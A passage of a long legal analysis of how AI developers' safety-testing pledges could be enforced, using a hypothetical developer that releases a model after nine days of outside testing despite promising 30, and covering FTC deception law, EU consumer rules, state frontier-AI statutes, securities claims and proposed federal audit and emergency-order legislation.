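The remaining element is materiality, which the FTC presumes for express claims because companies rarely advertise things that buyers ignore. B could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its customers choose models on price and performance. That might succeed for people who use a chatbot to plan holidays, but a small clinic that puts patient records into the model has an obvious reason to care who tested it.

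The FTC's draft statement goes much further than B's case requires. According to Mondaq, the agency believes that AI companies have represented for years, sometimes only by implication, that their systems aim to give the most accurate answers possible. On that view, secretly training a model to distort facts would be deceptive. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this a fairly aggressive theory of the agency's authority over AI models. If an implied promise of accuracy can support a deception claim, an express promise of 30 days' testing should easily do so. However, the draft would not bind a court even if the FTC adopted it.

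### Google's $22.5 million penalty

In 2012 the FTC accused Google of falsely claiming to follow a voluntary industry code. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would stop Google from tracking them for advertising, then placed tracking cookies on many of their devices. Google had also said that it followed the Network Advertising Initiative's code, which requires members of that industry group to disclose how they collect and use data. In a separate count, the FTC alleged that this claim was false because Google had broken the code by not disclosing the tracking.

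Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement shows that the FTC will bring such a charge, but no judge decided whether the charge about the code was correct.

The FTC could demand a penalty only because Google was already under an order. In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built on Gmail, and the FTC accused the company of using Gmail users' information in ways that broke its privacy promises. Google paid nothing in that case, but in 2011 it accepted a 20-year order that required outside privacy audits and forbade further misstatements about privacy. Breaking such an order carries civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as of 2025.

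The FTC could once get money for consumers in a first case by asking a federal judge to order refunds under section 13(b) of the Act. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that section 13(b) doesn't allow this. To get refunds from a company that has broken no specific FTC rule, the agency must now usually win an administrative case and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

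A first deceptive statement therefore normally leads to an order about future conduct, with no payment. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but these mainly apply to companies that break an existing order or a specific rule. An order forbidding B to misstate its testing wouldn't require any testing, so B could comply by deleting the sentence and giving evaluators nine days for every future model.

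Google is in a weaker position here than its rivals because its 2011 FTC order, which lasts until at least 2031, forbids it to misstate how far it complies with any privacy, security or other compliance programme, whoever sponsors it. If Google falsely claimed to follow the Accord or SAFA's rules, the FTC could argue that this broke the order and seek a penalty immediately. Google would reply that the order is about privacy and that a one-page pledge isn't a compliance programme.

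### The European rule on codes of conduct

European Union law deals with broken code commitments expressly. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if:

- the trader has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
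- the trader says in its marketing or other dealings with consumers that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

The Directive defines a code of conduct broadly enough to include an agreement among companies that the law does not require. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was probably firm and verifiable enough, but the promise to hold back dangerous models probably was not, because its thresholds could be moved. The Accord would probably not be firm enough. SAFA's rules might satisfy the whole test if members advertised that they followed them, but this article would not apply to a member that never mentioned SAFA to consumers.

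Article 6(1) fits B's sentence even better. It covers false information about a product's main characteristics, which under the Directive include the tests carried out on it. A consumer authority could therefore act against B without deciding whether B's agreement with A and C is a code.

National authorities enforce these rules. When several of them act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine in each country must be at least 4 per cent of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. The Directive protects only consumers, so a bank that bought B's model would need another legal basis for a claim.

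### State attorneys general, customers and rivals

Many American states' consumer protection statutes let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation, up to $40,000 per violation in Iowa. After *AMG*, a state can therefore be a bigger financial threat to a developer than the FTC.

On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, filed separate suits against OpenAI. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states accuse the company of misleading users about whether its safety testing was adequate while weakening safeguards to make more money. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them.

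These suits may produce the first rulings on how an ordinary user would understand an AI company's statements about testing. But they are mostly about harm to children and dangerous advice, so a ruling might offer little guidance on a pledge to give outside evaluators access.

B might object that a statement about its testing process is not advertising. Nike made a similar argument in California after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying in press releases and letters about working conditions at its suppliers' factories in Asia. In *Kasky v Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held four to three that these were commercial statements, so the state's laws on false advertising could apply to them. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether its statements were false.

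Kasky could not bring that case today, because in 2004 California's voters limited such suits to people who have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for B's model because of the promised testing could probably meet that condition. In *Kwikset v Superior Court* (2011), the same court let buyers sue over locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." even though the locks worked. Someone who uses B's model for free would find it much harder to sue.

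Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but A and C have a similar claim of their own. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising has hurt its sales or reputation. A would have to link lost sales to one sentence on B's website, which is about as hard as proving contract damages. An order to take the sentence down would be easier to get, because since 2020 the statute has presumed irreparable harm once the claimant shows a violation. The order would correct the advertisement, but B could keep selling the model.

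### What investors can claim

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. An investor who sues must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused a loss.

Courts distinguish between specific claims and aspirations. Investors in Hewlett-Packard sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of the ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states rejected the claim. The judges reasoned that a code of ethics expresses how people should behave and doesn't guarantee that everyone will. A developer could similarly argue that the word "should" in the Accord expresses an aspiration and guarantees nothing.

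An explosion in one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 people in April 2010, and investors sued, alleging that the company had published accident rates that understated its injuries. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. Accident rates can be checked against records, and so can the number of days of access a developer gives evaluators.

A public offering of shares increases a developer's legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in the registration document for its shares, even if the mistake was honest. Investors don't normally have to show that they read the document. The statute that protects many predictions and plans from securities suits excludes initial public offerings, so a promise about future testing gets less protection in the registration document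 for such an offering than in a later annual report. After the listing, investors bringing a Rule 10b-5 class action can often rely on a presumption that the share price reflected the company's public statements.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that the price rose by more than 34 per cent on the first day. Section 11 measures a buyer's loss from no higher than the offer price, so someone who paid $111.50 that morning has no loss to claim under it while the shares trade above $83. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

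In its filing, Anthropic describes decisions on whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls, and does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Such warnings help a company only if it is honest about what has already happened. In 2023 the same appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that misuse of its users' data could hurt the business, when the company allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. Anthropic does describe one case of misuse in its filing. In 2025, hackers it linked to the Chinese state tried to use its coding tool against about 30 targets.

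Dario Amodei was less guarded on the day of the listing, when he wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This promise is weaker than it sounds because the test is the company's own confidence. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v Laborers District Council* (2015), a section 11 case, that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor suing over Amodei's promise would therefore want internal messages showing that Anthropic had released a model without that confidence.

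The investor might also compare the promise with the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but will not slow development unilaterally. The promise and the filing are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would take time over each of its own models, but an investor could reasonably have understood him to promise more.

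### The FTC investigation and the Accord

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the organisation that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to examine incidents involving their agents. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long.

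The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company filed for its offering (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. By 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic and given no date for the testimony.

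The FTC asked for marketing materials (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*), which it would need to build a deception case, but it also asked about security incidents and safeguards. The investigation began in the summer, so a breach of the Accord can't have been the original reason for it, and nothing public suggests that the FTC has since begun investigating one.

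Section 5 applies to what companies tell consumers, so the FTC might be able to bring a deception case over the Accord even if the Accord doesn't provide for its own enforcement. House Speaker Mike Johnson's description of the Accord as "a statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations", quoted by ABC News, doesn't rule that out.

The wording is a bigger obstacle. The word "should" gives the FTC little to disprove, although the final statement that the companies are "committed to doing this" is more promising. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already operates all four layers of controls. If that is correct, the companies said nothing false by signing, and the FTC would have no case until one of them dropped a layer and still claimed to have it.

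The companies' later reports on their compliance would be better evidence than the Accord itself. If a signatory announced on 31 December that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, the FTC could treat the announcement as a false statement of fact. The FTC would still have to show that the announcement mattered to consumers, and it would have to be willing to bring the case. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. He would therefore be accusing a company of misleading the public about an agreement his own administration arranged.

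### Why vague promises are safer

These rules give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. If B promises "rigorous independent testing" and the testing lasts nine days, it is hard to prove that the testing was not rigorous, but if B had promised 30 days, a single log would be enough to prove the promise was broken. A developer that makes modest but precise promises can therefore face more legal risk than one that makes ambitious but vague ones. Developer D, which promises nothing and tests nothing, may face the least risk, because silence is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading.

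A serious drawback of enforcing safety pledges through consumer law is that each successful case may lead other companies to write "aim to" instead of "will". California's ban on false safety statements by frontier developers doesn't remove the problem, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

Since 27 September 2026, the EU has required traders that make claims about their future environmental performance to have a detailed public plan with measurable, dated targets and regular checks by an independent expert. Without the plan, a claim can be misleading even if nobody can prove it false. A similar rule for AI would make it riskier for a developer to say "we will test rigorously" than "we will test for 30 days". Some developers might respond by no longer talking about safety.

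### Whether B's statement is actionable

B's sentence about 30 days is actionable because it was specific, B used it to sell the model, and it was false on the day of release. The obstacles and consequences depend on who brings the claim.

| Who acts against B | Main obstacle | What B could face |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Showing that the testing period mattered to consumers | An order; penalties only if B breaks it |
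| State attorney general | Differences between state statutes | Penalties for a first violation, and an order |
| Paying customer in California | Showing that they relied on the sentence and lost money | A refund, and perhaps an order |
| A or C | Linking lost sales to the sentence | Damages, and an order to remove the sentence |
| Consumer authority in the EU | Showing that the sentence could have affected a purchase | An order, and possibly a fine |
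| Investor, under Rule 10b-5 | Proving knowledge or recklessness, and a loss that the falsehood caused | Damages |

The result would have been different if B's page had said only that it "works with independent evaluators", because that was true. If B had kept its agreement with A and C private and said nothing about testing to anyone else, buyers would have had no statement to rely on, and A and C would have had only their contract claim.

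A, B and C can reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring a precise statement about the past:

> 20. When a Party releases a covered model, it shall state, on the page where it sells the model, how many full days of access the Evaluator had to that version before release. The Party shall use the figure the Evaluator has confirmed in writing.

Under clause 20, B would have had to either print "9 days" beside its new model or publish a figure that the evaluator's records could disprove.

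## Backing a private agreement with public law

Clause 20 would require B to publish an accurate figure, but it can't apply to Developer D, which signed nothing and makes no claims about testing. Only public law can impose duties on D without its consent. Public law can also allow someone other than B's competitors to enforce B's promises.

The table compares five ways to back a private agreement with public law. Some entries come from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed.

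| Form of backing | Who is covered | Who enforces | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for breaking a published framework (California, New York) | Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | State attorneys general; in New York, also a financial regulator | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York |
| A code as a route to compliance (EU) | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
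| Promises to an authority that could object | Only a company that needs the authority's cooperation | That authority | For foreign investment deals, $5 million or the value of the deal, if higher; for OpenAI's 2025 terms, no fixed sum |
| Approved or compulsory auditors (Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | Large developers | Attorneys general | $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act |
| An industry body with statutory power (brokers, electricity) | The whole industry | The body, under a federal agency | Fines; brokers can also lose the right to trade |

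### Penalties for breaking a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a company, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), counts indirectly controlled companies as affiliates, so B couldn't drop below the revenue threshold by moving its model to a sister company.

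The duty to follow the framework gives legal force to promises a company wrote for itself. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the penalty for breaching that duty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The state's attorney general brings the case, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so A and C would have no claim of their own under this law.

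A company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, but it would penalise a developer that kept such a promise on its website and ignored it.

B would owe a penalty only if its framework contained the 30-day promise. If a court counted the early release as one violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million. B would earn that back in 1.6 hours at sales of $15 million a day, so the penalty might embarrass B but would not deter it.

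SB 53 would change less for D. If D is large enough, it must publish a framework and describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it can write that it relies on its own staff and so comply without changing what it does.

Employees gain more from the law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates. The law protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR, so employees would still need something like clause 8.

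New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

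New York differs from California mainly in having a specialised regulator. Davis Polk describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act and enforce parts of it, while the attorney general enforces others. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering those filings (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can make rules, so it could clarify vague terms without waiting for the legislature. The office probably could not use a transparency law to impose a minimum testing period.

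Both laws face opposition from the Trump administration. In December 2025 Trump directed the US attorney general by executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy lawyer Alan Butler argues that the president has no authority to eliminate such laws. He is right that an executive order alone can't repeal a state statute. Developers have to comply until a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

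### The European code and commitments that become binding

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties and uses a voluntary code to fill in the details. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has some duties. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

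In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted after consulting companies and civil society. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission this by other adequate means, and the Commission warned that such companies could expect more requests for information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

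Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers under Article 101 for intentional or negligent infringements. A company that breaks the Code does not automatically commit an infringement, because it might have met its legal duty in another way. But the Commission must take promises made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

If the Commission is considering whether to demand changes to a model, it can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding by decision and close the case.

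EU competition law has a similar procedure. In 2009, for example, Microsoft offered to show European users of Windows a screen for choosing among rival web browsers, and the Commission made the offer binding. An update later removed the screen for about 15 million users. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million without having to prove that the original conduct was unlawful.

Article 101 is less explicit than the competition rules, which list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine. It covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", so a developer could argue that the Commission did not request what the developer itself had offered. The Commission would probably answer that an offer becomes an official measure once a decision makes it binding, and a careful decision would state this explicitly.

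If B sells its model in the EU, its nine days of testing would not automatically break the Act, because neither the Act nor the Code requires 30 days. But B could offer 30 days for its future models during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepted, A and C could no longer release B from the promise, because B would owe it to the Commission. If $15 million a day were B's only revenue, its annual turnover would be about $5.5 billion and its maximum fine about $164 million. This fine is far more than California's penalty but less than the $315 million B gained.

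D would gain nothing by refusing to sign the Code, because it would then have to explain why releasing a powerful model that no outsider had tested was an adequate way to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### Promises to an authority that could object

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its main operating company into a public benefit corporation that could raise money from investors more easily. A non-profit controlled the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states. Either could have gone to court to oppose the plan. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Under the terms:

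- the non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors;
- directors who decide questions of safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the non-profit's board can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model;
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

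Unlike the signatories of the White House Accord, OpenAI got something it wanted in return for its promises. The terms also bar directors from citing lost sales as a reason to skip a safeguard, which addresses the conflict of interest that makes promises about model releases unreliable.

OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general have two weaknesses. First, the committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so, and the terms don't define when a model is too dangerous to release. Second, the attorneys general had the most influence before the restructuring closed. If OpenAI broke a promise now, they would have to ask a court for a remedy.

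The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security, has stronger powers after a deal closes. If a company promises to reduce the risk in a mitigation agreement, the committee can clear a deal that it might otherwise have asked the president to block.

The statute lets the committee enter into such an agreement only if it decides that the terms resolve its concerns. It must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether someone can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor and enforce them. Connor Martin, who objected to "believe" and "should" in the Accord, used to negotiate these agreements. "We believe each company should implement robust internal controls" would probably fail all three tests. Clauses 9 to 11 would do much better, because they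 specify a testing period, an access log and an outsider who certifies the result.

Breaking a mitigation agreement can cost $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The committee can also reopen its review of the deal after a serious intentional breach. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly.

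Arrangements like these would bind B only if B needed an official decision. If a foreign fund wanted to buy a large stake in B, the committee could ask for conditions on who may access B's model weights. The committee would struggle to justify requiring 30 days of safety testing unless the foreign investment made testing necessary. D would have no obligations as long as it had no deal that an authority could oppose. This method therefore works well for governing one company's restructuring but badly for setting an industry standard.

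### Auditors the law approves or requires

A company that promises an "independent audit" usually chooses the auditor, and a statute can limit that choice. California legislators proposed two ways of doing so in 2025. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report auditors' misconduct. Under SB 813, as introduced, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify models, and a developer with a certified model would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Certification would be optional. A drafter should check the current status of both bills before writing "state-approved auditor" into a contract.

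Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would introduce audits nationally. It separates whether a company follows its own framework from whether that framework is good enough, two questions that are often confused in pledges.

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to answer the first question. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

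A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

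If the organisation recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The organisation would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for rejecting the advice, though Commerce could make some corrections compulsory through regulations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but has asked for more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

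The bill would not have stopped B from releasing its model on the ninth day. It sets no minimum testing period, and an organisation that reports every six months could easily publish its findings after a launch. By the day of release, B would have had to publish a report on how far outsiders had helped assess the model, much as clause 20 requires. If D were large enough, it would have to pay for auditors it never agreed to and publish their conclusions, so its customers would at least learn what it had left untested.

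### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

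A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order. The order would solve several problems that a contract leaves to the drafter. It would bind affiliates and successors automatically, so B couldn't use a sister company to release the model. It would normally cover models built by modifying the original weights. A judge could enforce it without proof of irreparable harm, which A would normally have to show to stop a release under a contract.

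Defying an order could cost B $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. B earns $15 million a day, so it would still make money by keeping the model on sale. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably matter more to B's executives.

These powers would cover D as well as B, but only in an emergency, and releasing a model after nine days of testing does not prove that the model is about to cause a catastrophe.

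### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The bill grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which industry, civil society and labour groups opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

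By then the politics of the bill had changed because Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, with control starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. If the current Congress ends in early January without passing the bill, a member will have to reintroduce it. A president who opposes the bill could veto it. Democrats have won 259 House seats, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member votes.

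Trahan and Obernolte's original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In an outline of 19 November, Trahan proposed that states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, no full text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

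Neither approach should affect A and C's contract claim. The original bill preserves general state laws that don't single out AI developers, including ordinary contract law.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day, which would exceed B's daily sales. But the bill covers a system offered to others only if it earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. On that description, the bill might not cover B's new model on the day of its release.

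### Industry bodies with statutory power

FINRA, the brokers' organisation that Demis Hassabis used as a model for an AI standards body, can discipline a member without first going to court. Membership is normally compulsory, so leaving FINRA usually means leaving the business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over misleading information and system failures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

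Electricity companies founded the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, after a blackout in the north-east, and for decades it published reliability standards that it could not enforce. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a faulty alarm system left operators unaware. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found several violations of the voluntary standards and recommended making compliance compulsory.

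Congress did so in 2005. It let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission choose one organisation to write and enforce standards, and the commission chose the council's successor. The first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007. Breaking one could cost up to $1 million a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. After a blackout in Florida in 2008, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million.

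The change took less than four years, partly because the industry already had detailed standards to submit for approval. Developers therefore have a reason to write precise private rules now, even if some companies don't join. If SAFA produced a workable standard for testing models, Congress could later make it compulsory. The comparison is limited, however, because engineers knew that trees near power lines cause blackouts, whereas developers and evaluators still disagree about which test results show that a model is dangerous.

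Giving a body like the Council statutory power would change the invented case more than any other route. The body could require 30 days of testing from every developer. B couldn't avoid this requirement by resigning, and D would have to test its model even though it had signed nothing.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

The US Constitution makes it risky to let a majority of companies write binding rules for the rest. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. The Court objected that Congress had given power over a business to private parties whose interests might conflict with its own. A law that made any testing rule approved by A, B and C binding on D would repeat this arrangement.

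Congress can still use a private body if a public agency supervises it. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised coal statute because industry boards only proposed prices and a federal commission decided on them. The Court clarified the rule in *FCC v Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company helps calculate what telecoms firms must pay into it. The Court upheld this system by six votes to three because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions.

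The law is less clear on how much enforcement a private body may carry out before an agency steps in. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't do this before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm in the meantime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The appeals court did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional, and its reasoning covered expulsion, not fines that a firm can challenge before paying.

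Courts have disagreed more over horse racing. In 2020 Congress recognised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC could do little more than check that the Authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. Two other appeals courts then sided with the Authority. The Texas court accepted the amended rulemaking in 2024 but held that the Authority still had too much independent power to investigate and punish. Three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside all three later decisions and told the courts to reconsider. Legislators designing an AI body should look for the new rulings before relying on any of the old ones.

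These cases affect clause 3, under which B must obey an order from the Council first and challenge it afterwards. That is acceptable in a contract because B agreed to it. If a statute forced D to join the Council, D could object that the same clause let a private body shut down its product before any official could look at the case. A 21-day suspension is milder than expulsion, but a safer statute would let the Council recommend a suspension and have an agency order it within a day or two.

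The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its verification organisations assess and recommend, while the Commerce Department writes the regulations and issues the emergency orders.

### Capture, rigidity and cost

Backing the agreement with a law also protects companies that want to keep their promises. If D has to test its models too, B loses less by testing its own, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Testing required by law carries far less antitrust risk than testing that competitors agree on among themselves.

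One objection is that the industry will end up controlling its supervisors. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose and pay its own verification organisation, which gives the organisation a reason to keep its client happy. The bill would also protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The government's main threat would be to withdraw an organisation's licence, for instance if it had missed inadequate safeguards in a model it verified. That is a real threat to a firm with no other business, but it would be stronger if the Commerce Department assigned organisations to developers, because this would remove the incentive to please a client.

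Critics also worry that a statute will freeze rules that soon go out of date. Fathom answers that legislators should set the goal and let competing organisations improve the tests. The FRONTIER Act does this for testing methods but not for its coverage. It would let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

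Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, raised a related objection at a debate in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he opposed a three-year limit on state regulation because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That time limit comes from the earlier Great American AI Act draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced limits state laws with no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to that act.

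Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in the same debate that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity and adoption.

The burden on small companies is a weaker objection to frontier laws than to AI regulation in general. SB 53's framework duty doesn't apply to a start-up that builds on someone else's model, or to a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. But the Act would require every frontier developer to report on new models and safety incidents, even a small one such as a university spin-off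 that had trained one very large model.

### Putting the 30 days into B's framework

A, B and C don't need to wait for Congress to give their agreement some public backing. California already penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, and the companies can decide what goes into theirs. They could add:

> 21. Each Party shall include clauses 9 and 11 in every safety framework that a law requires it to publish. It may weaken or remove them there only with the consent that clause 17 requires.

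If B then released its model on the ninth day, it would break both the contract and its published framework. California's attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that A, B and C had exchanged promises or that customers had relied on them. The possible $1 million penalty would add little to the $84 million due under clause 14, but fear of a complaint from B in return might deter A and C from enforcing the contract, and the attorney general wouldn't have that worry.

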